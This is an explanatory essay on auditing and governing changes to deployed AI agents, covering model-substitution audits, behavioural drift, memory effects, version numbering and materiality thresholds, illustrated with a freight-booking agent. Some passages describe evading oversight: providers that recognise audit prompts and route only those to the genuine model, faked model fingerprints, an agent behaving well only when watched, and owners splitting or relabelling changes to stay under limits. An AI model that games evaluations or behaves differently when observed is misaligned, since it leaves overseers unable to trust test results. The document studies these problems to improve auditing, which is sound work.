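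where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pairs. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose the old freight agent always replies "confirmed", while the new one replies "confirmed" half the time and "booked" the other half. Two old replies always match, two new ones match half the time, and so do an old one and a new one. The squared distance is $1 + 0.5 - 2\times 0.5 = 0.5$. If both versions had used the same mixture of words, it would be 0.

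Real samples from one source never give exactly 0, so the tester has to estimate how much distance chance alone produces. They shuffle the two piles together, deal the texts into two new piles, recompute the distance, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, they conclude that the sources differ.

The method did poorly against a provider that wanted to hide a swap. Cai and colleagues replaced models with quantised versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely and cost less to run. For the smaller models, the test had less than 20% power, and often close to 5%, even when every reply came from the cheaper version. It worked better for larger models, but when the provider mixed the two versions and only a fifth of replies came from the cheaper one, the power fell to about 5%, which is how often the test would wrongly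 flag an honest provider. Mixing works so well because the squared distance is multiplied by $\rho^2$ when a share $\rho$ of the replies comes from a substitute, so at one fifth only a twenty-fifth of it remains.

False alarms are also a problem. Cai and colleagues note that the distance between two reputable services running the same model can be large because their software differs. They regard secure hardware, which can prove through attestation what is running, as the most robust solution, but providers have to choose to offer it.

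### Newer audits of paid services

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. Eleven failed a check of whether the replies matched the advertised model. On a medical exam, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google. Such a check can only suggest which model is answering, and passing it once doesn't show that the reseller will still be running the same model next week, so there is good reason to keep auditing.

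Honest services make the auditor's job harder because they run one model in many ways. They can change the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, or discourage repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit to allow for this. The auditor runs their own copy of the advertised model and works out how improbable each token of a reply is under it. Write $s_t$ for the improbability of token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ for the average improbability of the tokens the model would produce at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ for the variance. The reply's score is

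$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

A different temperature shifts the scores of all the replies together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. A substitute model tends to produce some replies that are improbable even at that temperature. The auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and compares this count with the genuine model's counts under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

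Mei and colleagues tested their audit on 16 combinations of substitute model and request type, with one reply in ten coming from the substitute. With 200 requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. In a comparison on short replies, Gao's test and a later one had no power to detect substitution. Across 26 honest services, the audit raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. It cost less than 16 cents in paid requests and took a few minutes of computing.

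But it almost completely missed one substitute, the previous release of the advertised model. When this release came from the developer's own platform and wrote long replies, the audit's power never rose above 7%, even when a quarter of the replies were substitutes. That is worrying because moving between neighbouring releases is one of the most common changes to an agent. False alarms matter for agents too. One service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the audits with short replies and 99% of those with long ones. The freight agent also has a system prompt, so it might fail on its first day. The audit also needs a copy of the advertised model, which rules out models whose developers keep them private.

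Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, need only the replies. Their audit, IRIS, asks a service for random digits or coin tosses, because models have different habits when they try to be random. A program trained on replies from known models then labels each new reply as typical or untypical of the advertised one. If $\alpha$ is the share of genuine replies that look untypical, $q$ the share for the substitute, and $f$ the share the auditor observes, the estimated proportion of substituted traffic is

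$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}.$$

For example, if 1% of genuine replies and 61% of the substitute's look untypical, and the auditor finds that 19% of the replies it samples do, about 30% of the traffic is going to the substitute. When 30% of traffic did go to a substitute, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that its probes could separate well. IRIS estimated the proportion to within four percentage points if it had replies from the substitute on file, but otherwise it could give only a lower bound.

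IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute to differences in numerical precision and low-level software. That would be a success for someone who cares about any difference, but the importer only wants its bookings made as before and might consider all 14 results false alarms.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The natural comparison for a modified agent is with its baseline, whatever model was behind it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always gives the same first word to the same prompt, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the model is enough to break the tie, so that only one of the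 words appears.

The tester finds five such prompts and records 50 answers to each. Later, they ask each prompt three more times and see how far the mix of answers has moved. If two words are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same word all three times in a quarter of checks, so a result from one prompt is weak evidence. This happens on all five prompts by chance in only about one in a thousand checks.

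Chauvin and colleagues score detection methods by how often they rate a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 0.5. Their own method scored 0.90, with hourly checks costing about $2 a year. The next best method that uses only text scored 0.61 at the same cost. They also checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matches a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The method doesn't work on every service, because they found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of the 131 they searched.

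The freight company could use this to monitor its model supplier, and it would probably detect change (a) within a day. But like a hash, it reacts to changes far too small to affect a booking. If run directly on the model, it would also miss change (c), because the harmful line is in the code around the model.

### Scoring how much an agent has changed

Perrier and Bennett propose five scores, each between 0 and 1, for measuring how much an agent has changed and in what respects.

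| Score | How the tester obtains it | In the freight agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiability | Start several copies from one prompt, ask each who it is, and take the largest share that agree with one expected answer | Ten new instances state their name and role |
| Continuity | Take the share of questions about earlier steps in a session that the agent answers correctly | It still knows a booking number from an hour ago |
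| Consistency | Reword a question several ways and take the share of pairs of answers that agree | "Is it confirmed?" and "Has the carrier accepted?" get matching answers |
| Persistence | Ask about identity and goals in successive sessions and measure how close each answer is to the next | Its account of its job is similar on Monday and Tuesday |
| Recovery | Push the agent off course, correct it, and measure how much of the distance it makes up | It returns to its normal carriers after a misleading message |

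Perrier and Bennett tested these scores on agents running on GPT-4o mini, in five experiments, one for each score. Identifiability was 0 in all five because the agents didn't state their assigned name and role closely enough, though Perrier and Bennett suggest the matching rule may have been too strict. Consistency was 1 in four experiments but 0 in the one designed to test it with reworded questions, so an agent can look consistent when its consistency hasn't been properly tested.

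The persistence score has a more basic weakness. If $F_t$ is the agent's account of itself in session $t$ and $d$ is the distance between two accounts, each pair of neighbouring sessions contributes

$$1 - \frac{d(F_t, F_{t+1})}{\text{largest distance between any two sessions}},$$

and the score is the average of these. (The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose an agent drifts steadily in one direction over eleven sessions. Each step is a tenth of the total distance, so the agent scores 0.9, however far it has gone. An agent that merely alternates between two slightly different wordings scores about 0. Perrier and Bennett's definition of identity compares every pair of times, which catches slow drift, but this score throws that advantage away. A relying party would do better to measure the distance from the baseline directly.

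*Identity Is More Than Recall*, published in September 2026, compares what an agent can state about itself with what it does. Its test set, PAI-Bench, has sixteen invented profiles, each with a name, a mission, values, and an earlier agent it descends from. The researchers installed every profile in agents running on three versions of GPT-5.6 and asked each agent 32 questions, for 1,536 answers in total. Depending on the question, the agent had to state a fact, describe itself, choose between options according to its values, resist a false claim about its past, or accept an authorised update.

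The agents named their predecessor in all 48 combinations of profile and model when asked directly, but in only one when asked to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from. In a follow-up with eight profiles, the researchers replaced the general wording with a list of the facts they wanted. The number of self-descriptions containing the name, the predecessor and the correct way to address a colleague rose from none to seven. An agent may therefore leave something out because of how a tester phrased the question, so the tester should ask the old and new versions exactly the same questions.

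Recalling the facts in a profile also didn't guarantee acting on them. On one set of eight profiles, the models Luna and Sol scored 76% and 78% for recall, but 56% and 80% for behaving according to the profile. Testing recall alone would have missed this difference in behaviour.

Most of these scores came from another AI model acting as judge, and they depended heavily on which model was used. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 graded the same 768 answers on a five-step scale, they agreed exactly on 48%, and Claude's average was 12.5 percentage points lower. If a certifier tested the freight agent with one judge in January and the other in June, its score could drop by that much even if every answer were the same. The certifier can avoid this by keeping the January answers and having the June judge grade both sets. PAI-Bench compared separate installations, using one answer per question,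 so it has not yet tested the same agent before and after an upgrade.

### When restoring the instructions doesn't restore the behaviour

An owner who finds that an edit has made an agent worse will usually undo it. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether that is enough to restore the earlier behaviour of an agent with memory, using one that ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited version told it to be concise, decisive and sparing with caveats.

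Tallam tested the agent under four conditions. In the control, it had the original description and no memory. In the edit-only condition, it had the edited description and no memory. In the third, it had the edited description and could store memories from repeated conversations in which users asked for speed and confidence. In the last, Tallam restored the original description but left those memories in place.

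Each version then advised on five ambiguous problems, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment or install a security patch without full information. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 7, and the table shows the averages.

| What the judge scored | Control | Edit only | Edit and memory | Original restored, memory kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited style | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
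| Match with current description | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Bias towards action | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Restoring the description did not restore the behaviour. The score for the edited style had risen from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell back only to 5.4, so the share of the shift that remained was

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0} = 0.68.$$

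That would be 0.32 on Perrier and Bennett's recovery score. Anyone reading the agent's instructions would have seen the careful original, but its answers were still much closer to the edited style.

This is a small, preliminary experiment with one family of models, five problems and an AI judge. The stored conversations explicitly asked for speed, and no condition gave them to an agent that had kept its original description throughout. Such an agent might have become just as hasty, in which case the conversations alone would explain the result. The practical conclusion for a relying party is the same either way, because the behaviour remained different after the owner had undone the edit.

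Tallam later ran a pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten problems and a fixed memory of 50 general technical questions and answers. It measured how far each reply's meaning was from the control's, without an AI judge. After the original description was restored, GPT-4o mini's replies were on average still 78% as far from the control as they had been with the edited description and the memory. For Claude, the figure was 80%.

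The raw distances make those figures weaker support than they appear. On GPT-4o mini, the edit alone moved replies by 0.153, and the restored agent with memory was 0.149 away. On Claude the figures were 0.130 and 0.145. Adding almost any text to a model's input might move its replies that far. The pilot had no condition that restored the description and cleared the memory, and Tallam says it can't separate the effect of memory from that of any other change in context.

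If the freight company announces that it has gone back to last month's prompt, the importer shouldn't assume that last month's agent is back, because the notes from change (d) are still there. The company could run the restored prompt on the same bookings with and without the notes to see whether the agent still behaves differently and whether the notes are the cause.

### What the tests can miss

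One model can give different answers on different machines, even with the randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the full replies never matched exactly. A tester can therefore conclude little from a difference between two versions without knowing how much one version's replies vary. Tallam's pilot doesn't report this variation, because it compared each control reply only with itself, which gave a difference of zero. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. A warehouse that ran a test every week at 5% significance should expect two or three false alarms a year from an agent that never changed.

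Rare failures are harder to detect, because they can matter a lot without changing the average much. Suppose a new version of the freight agent puts frozen fish into an unrefrigerated container once in every 10,000 bookings, costing the importer $300,000 each time. The average loss is $30 a booking, but a sample of 588 bookings has only a 6% chance of including even one such failure. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$, or 0.5% for 588 bookings. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 bookings without a failure.

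A certifier can speed this up by giving the agent several hundred invented fish shipments that each include the rare situation, but the agent or its owner may recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends the matches to the advertised model, and sends everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the same concern about specially constructed queries, so its test uses ordinary-looking ones. IRIS could be recognised because it asks for a string of coin tosses, which is an unusual request for a booking agent. Fingerprints can also be faked. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

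The warehouse's slow count of trucks doesn't have this problem. Every booking in it is real, so an agent that behaved well only when watched would have to behave well all the time. A certifier could also compare an agent's results on staged and real bookings of the same type. If the agent did much better on the staged ones, the certifier would have good reason to distrust the staged results.

Two versions can also get similar scores but behave quite differently. Cai and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its quantised version scored 77.8%, so a provider could swap one for the other with little risk of detection by that test. In Perrier and Bennett's experiment, agents with and without a memory search tool both got perfect persistence scores, but those with the tool wrote worse plans.

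At the port, 2% of confirmed trucks might fail to arrive under both versions of the freight agent. If the old version's failures were spread through the day and the new version's all fell at 6 a.m., when an entire shift is waiting, the warehouse would be much worse off. The warehouse could test the early trucks separately, but if they make up a tenth of its bookings, it would need 5,880 bookings to collect 588 early ones. It should also choose which groups to test before it looks at the results, because if it tests twenty groups at 5% significance, one is likely to look bad by chance.

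### Whether users still think of it as theirs

People who use an agent every day judge whether an update has replaced it without running tests like these. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* suggests that they draw on how they recognise the agent (its voice, for example), how it usually behaves, and what they have been through together. Some features matter much more than others in this judgement, and which ones matter most may depend on the relationship.

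The paper presents a theory without its own experiment, but it cites some existing evidence. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that people judging whether a human is still the same person give particular weight to traits that affect relationships. In a short experiment, Aylett and colleagues (2013) moved an artificial character between bodies, and its memory of earlier interactions was not enough to convince people that it was the same character. Major updates to companion chatbots have led some users to describe a loss and ask for the old version back.

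A companion's user may rely mostly on that judgment, so an update that changes no test scores could still remove what they valued. By contrast, the freight agent's messages to the importer read exactly the same after change (c), and the importer would probably say it was the same agent, only quicker.

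## Deciding how much change is too much

The warehouse can learn from a test that 5% of confirmed trucks now fail to arrive, up from 2%, but somebody still has to decide whether that difference matters. A change is material if it is large enough, in a respect that a relying party cares about, to reopen what was agreed. The warehouse has no agreement with the freight company, so it would instead reconsider its own habit of calling in staff whenever the agent confirms a truck.

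### Why lines of code are a poor measure

A limit on edited lines would be the easiest rule to apply, because programmers' tools already count them. But it ranks the four test changes in the wrong order. Change (b), the harmless tidying, edits 10,000 lines, while change (c), which more than doubles the failures, edits one. Change (a) may also edit one line, the name of the model, and change (d) edits none.

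Any limit high enough to allow the tidying also allows the early confirmation. A limit of zero catches the early confirmation, but it also flags the tidying and still misses the months of accumulated notes.

Small edits can noticeably change how an agent behaves in a real product. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

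The size of an edit is useful for deciding how carefully to check it, though a large edit is only weak evidence that the agent has changed. Engineers who tidy 10,000 lines of code may intend to leave the agent's behavior the same, but they have many chances to make a mistake.

### Four kinds of rule

The strictest rule is that any change counts. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, applies this rule to models in its control *AI Model Version Pinning*, which requires a firm to fix an exact version of each approved model and to approve any new version from the provider before using it. When an agent's model changes, *Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and suspends the agent until it passes a new validation.

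Such a rule leaves little to argue about because nobody applying it has to judge how important a change is. That makes sense for models, since the effect of a swap is hard to predict. But the firm may not control when a swap happens. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) treats a migration forced by the provider as a new release that needs fresh testing, but the old model could become unavailable before the tests are finished. The FINOS control also doesn't cover change (c), which leaves the model unchanged. Extending it to all the agent's code would cover (c), but it would also cover every harmless edit.

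A second approach is to list the changes that count. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes reviews that compare two versions' permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies. With a list, reviewers can catch a danger before it does any harm. If the freight company lets its agent spend twice as much per booking, they can see the new permission at once, even if the agent doesn't use it for a year. But somebody has to think of each entry in advance.

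A list of changes that need approval can also grow too long. The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes technical rules on the models banks use to calculate credit risk, and therefore how much capital they need. Banks have had to get approval for a long list of changes to these models. According to the EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026), these requests for approval strained supervisors and delayed improvements. The EBA's draft keeps a short list of fundamental changes, such as a complete redesign, that always need approval. Most other changes would need approval only if their measured effect exceeded a limit.

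A limit on measured behaviour applies regardless of how the change came about. It allows the tidying, detects the early confirmation once there is enough evidence, and can detect slow drift from accumulated notes. Perrier and Bennett's tolerance $\epsilon$ is such a limit, although they leave its value open. However, testing takes time, and a limit on failed bookings won't reveal a leak of confidential prices.

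Specifying which direction of change the limit covers also helps. The EBA's thresholds apply to reductions in a bank's calculated risk, because those let it hold less capital. The warehouse has no reason to object if fewer trucks fail to arrive, unless it has adapted to the higher failure rate.

The fourth rule bases the limit on what the relying party could lose. Accountants use a related idea when they ask whether an error is material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), staff guidance from the US financial regulator, cites a standard under which an error matters if correcting it would probably have influenced a reasonable person relying on the report. By that standard, the importer and the warehouse can correctly reach different conclusions about the same change.

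| Rule | (a) New model | (b) 10,000 lines tidied | (c) Early confirmation | (d) Months of notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any new model version counts | Counts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A list: new permissions, new tools, when the agent confirms | Passes | Passes | Counts | Passes |
| Failures up by more than two points | Depends on the result | Passes | Counts | Depends on the result |
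| Possible loss to the relying party | Depends on the stakes | Passes | Counts for the warehouse | Depends on the stakes |

### What version numbers tell other people

Software developers have had a list rule for years, and the freight company's engineers probably use it. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a specification by GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner, gives each release three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The numbers depend on the software's public interface, which is the set of commands and data formats that other programs may use.

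Suppose a carrier's booking system is at version 2.4.1. If the carrier fixes a bug without affecting the interface, the next version is 2.4.2, a patch release. If it adds an optional field for refrigerated goods, the next version is 2.5.0, a minor release. If it renames the pickup date field, programs that use the old name will stop working. That is a breaking change, so the next version must be 3.0.0, a major release. The freight company can then set its software to accept any later version below 3.0.0. This works only if the carrier declares what its public interface is, and versions that start with 0 come with no promise of stability.

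Researchers have checked how well developers follow the rule in Maven Central, a large public library of Java software. *Semantic Versioning versus Breaking Changes* (2014) found breaking changes in about a third of releases, equally often in minor and major ones. On that evidence, version numbers were nearly useless as a warning. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with better tools and found that 83.4% of 119,879 upgrades complied with the rule.

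That figure somewhat overstates how well developers avoid unannounced breaking changes, because major releases and releases with version numbers starting with 0 comply whatever they contain. Among minor and patch releases, which are supposed to be safe, 20.1% broke something, though the share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Major version numbers also gave false alarms, since 38% of major releases contained no breaking change that the researchers' tool could detect.

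Results from other libraries also show that how often developers follow semantic versioning is a poor guide to how many users' programs will break. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) cites work by Decan and Mens that found most packages compliant in four libraries, including npm. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) found that 86.3% of upgrades in the Go language complied, yet 33.3% of the programs using them might be affected by breaking changes. Ochoa and colleagues estimated that only 7.9% of client programs in Maven would break on moving to the next release, mostly because clients didn't use the parts that had changed.

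*On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) points out that nobody can enforce the rule across a whole community, and that npm by default favours accepting compatible updates automatically. The malicious version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was numbered as a patch, the kind of update that users are encouraged to install without much thought.

Compatibility checks can also miss changes in an agent's behaviour. Ochoa and colleagues checked whether existing programs could still connect to the new version, but left out changes in behaviour that appear only when a program runs. The freight agent's early confirmation would pass their check because its wording and format are unchanged.

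### Version numbers for agents

*Agent Versioning and Lifecycle Management*, a guide from the agent directory A2A Registry, applies the three version numbers (major, minor and patch) to agents almost unchanged. Refining a prompt or improving performance is a patch if the agent's inputs and outputs keep to the same contract. Adding a skill is a minor release. Changing the model is "not inherently breaking", but the guide advises owners to treat it as a major change if it significantly alters the quality or format of the output.

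The advice about models is sensible, but applying it requires testing the agent. The advice about patches is riskier. Anthropic's limit on reply length was a refinement to a prompt, and the engineer who made change (c) could honestly have called it a performance improvement. The original specification is even more permissive, because it treats an update to software that a product depends on as compatible if the public interface stays the same. An owner could read that as permission to call a new model a patch.

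One remedy is to promise more than an interface. *ECM Contracts* (2026), which covers software modules for robots, counts a release as major if it might invalidate an existing use or approval, including through new permissions or changes to how the module recovers from errors. A release that is minor under ordinary rules can therefore be major under these. The freight agent's contract could include the meaning of "confirmed", and change (c) would then need a new first number.

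Another option is to version each layer separately. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, records separate versions for specifications, protocols, data formats and other layers. It also distinguishes code that someone has written from a change that is in effect. The warehouse needs to know when a change takes effect, because a new version that exists only on an engineer's laptop doesn't affect any trucks.

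The developer mdproctor chose a different test while designing a trust score for agents. Each agent gets a name such as claude:tarkus-reviewer@v1, and the version number changes only if the answer to "should this agent have to earn its reputation again?" is yes. A completely new role, a new power to make decisions or a significant loosening of its constraints would qualify, but tuning the prompt, adding worked examples or updating the memory would not.

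It is better to ask whether an agent's past conduct is still a guide to its future conduct than to ask how much of the agent is new. After change (c), the warehouse's 2% record is a poor guide to how the agent will handle confirmations, so in that respect the agent has changed too much. But it might be as good as ever at finding cheap carriers, and a single number can't represent both results. The list of exemptions is also doubtful, since a prompt edit or several months of notes can alter behaviour. It would be safer to treat those changes as usually minor and check some of them.

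### Setting the limit by possible loss

Suppose a re-test of the freight agent costs the importer €600. The importer makes 100 bookings a month and loses €1,000 on each one that fails. If an update raises the failure rate by three percentage points, three more bookings fail each month, costing €3,000. Let $q$ be the chance that the update causes such a rise. If the re-test would reveal it in time to avoid the loss, testing saves €3,000 × $q$ on average over one month, so it pays when

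$$q > \frac{600}{100 \times 0.03 \times 1{,}000} = 0.20.$$

Over one month, re-testing is worthwhile for an update with a 30% chance of causing this rise, but not for one with a 10% chance. The same formula gives different answers for other relying parties.

| Relying party | Bookings a month | Cost of a failed booking | Monthly loss from a three-point rise | Chance above which a re-test pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
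| The importer | 100 | €1,000 | €3,000 | 20% |
| A small furniture shop | 10 | €1,000 | €300 | Never, over one month |
| A vaccine importer | 100 | €20,000 | €60,000 | 1% |

If an update has a 5% chance of causing the rise, only the vaccine importer should pay for the test. The shop would be spending €600 to avoid a possible loss of €300, so it isn't careless to skip the test.

One month may be too short a period, though. Without a re-test, the importer would need roughly 230 bookings, or over two months, to notice the rise from its own records, even if it knew the old rate well. The rise would cost about €6,900 in that time, which lowers the threshold to about 9%. An imperfect test raises the threshold. If the test caught only 80% of such rises, the one-month threshold would go from 20% to 25%, before counting the cost of false alarms.

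The importer also has to estimate $q$, and a list of kinds of change helps with this. Ochoa and colleagues found that 5.0% of client programs would break after a patch release, 7.8% after a minor one and 11.7% after a major one. If a registry kept similar records for agents and the percentages were the same, an importer with a 9% threshold would re-test only after major releases.

The same reasoning can set a limit on behaviour. Suppose using the agent saves €50 a booking compared with a human broker whose bookings fail 2% of the time. For the ordinary importer, a rise of five percentage points in the agent's failure rate cancels that saving, since 5% of €1,000 is €50. For the vaccine importer, a rise of a quarter of a point is enough. If both choose by cost alone, the vaccine importer should return to the broker after change (c), while the ordinary importer should stay with the agent and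 ask for a lower price.

No single limit suits both customers, so a certifier that serves them could publish the measured failure rate with its margin of error and let each apply its own limit. Customers can also share the cost of testing. If ten firms like the importer split the €600, each pays €60, and the one-month threshold drops from 20% to 2%.

### Small changes that add up

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, starts with a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. But anyone who accepts that step every time has to conclude that a single grain is still a heap.

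An owner can take an agent through the same steps. Suppose the importer accepts any update that raises failures by no more than two points, and the freight company makes five updates that each add one point.

| Update | Failure rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the 2% baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 5% | 1 point | 3 points, over the limit |
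| 4 | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| 5 | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |

If the importer compares each version only with the one before, it approves all five updates and ends up losing an extra €5,000 a month. It would catch the third update by comparing each version with the one it examined when it signed up, even without knowing exactly when a good agent stops being good.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated approvals of diagnostic software to study this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. They scored the software on the share of sick patients it identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if it improved one score and lowered the other by no more than five points.

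In one simulation, each update lowered one of two scores by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the scores switching roles each time. Each update was therefore acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates left both scores 1.25 points lower. A policy that compared new software only with the latest approved version ended up approving software that was clearly worse on both scores.

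A fixed baseline also has a weakness. In another simulation, the software improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. The fixed-baseline policy did about as badly as approving everything, because the first version was no longer a demanding standard. If the freight agent's failure rate fell from 2% to 0.5% and the importer cut its spare stock accordingly, a later rise to 4% would hurt the importer but still be within two points of the original baseline.

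Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far, while limiting the total risk of error across all the tests. In their simulations, this controlled the decline and still let most good updates through. But if an agent has one unusually good month, its owner will find it harder to get later updates approved, so the researchers also designed a policy that tolerates occasional drops if the software improves overall.

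*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these guarantees fail when the data change over time. At a port, for example, winter storms could raise the failure rate of every version. To account for this, the freight company could keep the baseline version and run it and the modified version on the same bookings, allowing only one to send anything to a carrier. The company still wouldn't learn which of the trucks chosen by the other version would have come.

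Accountants have a reason to measure change both year by year and in total. In an example from the SEC's bulletin, a company overstates a debt by $20 a year for five years, dismissing each year's error as too small to matter, and ends up with a $100 overstatement. The staff want companies to measure both the latest error and the accumulated one, and to correct the accounts if either is material.

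Both measures matter for agents as well. Suppose failures have gradually risen to 7%, and the warehouse has started accepting a few more bookings than it can unload because it expects some trucks not to come. If the freight company restores the original agent overnight, the difference from the baseline is zero, but the warehouse faces a sudden five-point drop in failures, and trucks have to queue.

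### Balancing false alarms and missed changes

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Suppose a certifier runs 500 staged bookings on the baseline and 500 on the new version, and reports a change if the failure rate rises by more than the limit. The table gives approximate error rates for an agent whose true failure rate is still 2% and for one whose rate has risen to 5%.

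| Limit on the measured rise | False alarms, if the agent is still at 2% | Missed changes, if it is now at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 11% | 5% |
| 2 points | 1% | 22% |
| 3 points | Under 0.1% | 53% |

The limit has to be lower than the change the relying party wants to catch. A limit of three points misses a true three-point rise about half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the rise look slightly smaller as slightly larger.

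Whether to set the limit at one point or two depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one update in ten causes the three-point rise and the others have no effect, a one-point limit adds about 88 false alarms per 1,000 updates and prevents about 17 missed changes, compared with a two-point limit. The stricter limit is therefore worth having if a missed change does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm, which is almost certainly true for a vaccine importer. The furniture shop might prefer two points, because investigating a false alarm could cost it more than a month of slightly worse bookings.

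### Splitting and relabelling

An owner who knows the limit can split a change into stages that each stay below it. The freight company could introduce early confirmation for a third of its carriers at a time, so that each release adds one point to the failure rate. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline would eventually reveal this. The EBA's draft is meant to reveal it sooner, by requiring banks to group similar modifications to one rating system and assess their combined effect. Applying a new method to some types of collateral first and others later normally counts as one change, but a bank can assess the stages separately if they take more than a year and it notifies its supervisor of the plan.

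A modified agent can also stay within a limit on its average failure rate while its failures shift to the worst hour of the day. The EBA has banks assess a change separately for each rating system it affects, and a certifier could likewise report results for each route or time of day that a relying party has named.

Relabelling is even easier, because the owner only has to call a major change a patch. Changes should therefore be classified by someone who doesn't benefit from calling them minor, such as the certifier. The certifier could also re-test a random sample of supposed patches, so that the owner can't tell which releases will be checked.

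The owner might also alter the test. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* forbids a program that improves an agent from changing the criteria used to score it, and the same should go for the agent's owner. The EBA has a useful rule for banks, which must notify supervisors before making their own validation tests more lenient but can report stricter tests afterwards.

One way to game a test is to change what goes into it. If the freight agent stopped confirming difficult bookings, its failure rate among confirmed trucks would fall, but the importer's goods would sit in a factory. Anyone who sets a limit on failures therefore also needs to track the share of requests that the agent books.

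*Recursive Governance* has a gap that an owner could exploit without breaking any rule. After a model change, it discards the old pattern of normal behaviour and builds a new one from the new model, which makes sense for detecting faults in the new version. But unless the validation also compares results with earlier versions, each model is judged only against its own behaviour, and quality can decline gradually with each change.

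### Sharp lines and graded responses

A sceptic could reply that all these limits are arbitrary. If a 4.0% failure rate is acceptable, it is hard to see why 4.1% isn't, and the sorites paradox seems to show that no exact line can be right.

The warehouse has a reason to draw the line at 4%, which is its break-even point. Close to that point, the warehouse gains or loses very little per booking, so a small mistake about which side of the line the agent is on hardly matters. At 2% or 7%, it is clear which side the agent is on.

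The stronger complaint is that a tiny difference at the limit has a huge effect. If the warehouse does nothing at 4.0% and drops the agent completely at 4.1%, the freight company has reason to stay just below the limit and to dispute any result just above it. A graded response would make the change in consequences at each step smaller.

| Failures among confirmed trucks | What the warehouse does |
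| --- | --- |
| Up to 3% | Keeps a record |
| Over 3%, up to 4% | Asks the freight company what has changed and requests a re-test |
| Over 4%, up to 6% | Calls in staff only after the carrier also confirms |
| Over 6% | Ignores the agent's confirmations |

This approach draws three lines instead of one, so any objection to drawing lines applies to all three. But less depends on each line, and the early steps produce information before the warehouse has to do anything expensive.

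Large institutions already grade changes. Under the EBA's scheme, a bank needs approval for a material change, gives two months' notice of some others, and reports the rest afterwards. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US government agencies, used to make providers ask permission for significant changes. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced an optional process in which providers notify customers instead. Under its *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a change to the class of certification still needs a new assessment, and providers classify other significant changes as routine, adaptive or transformative.

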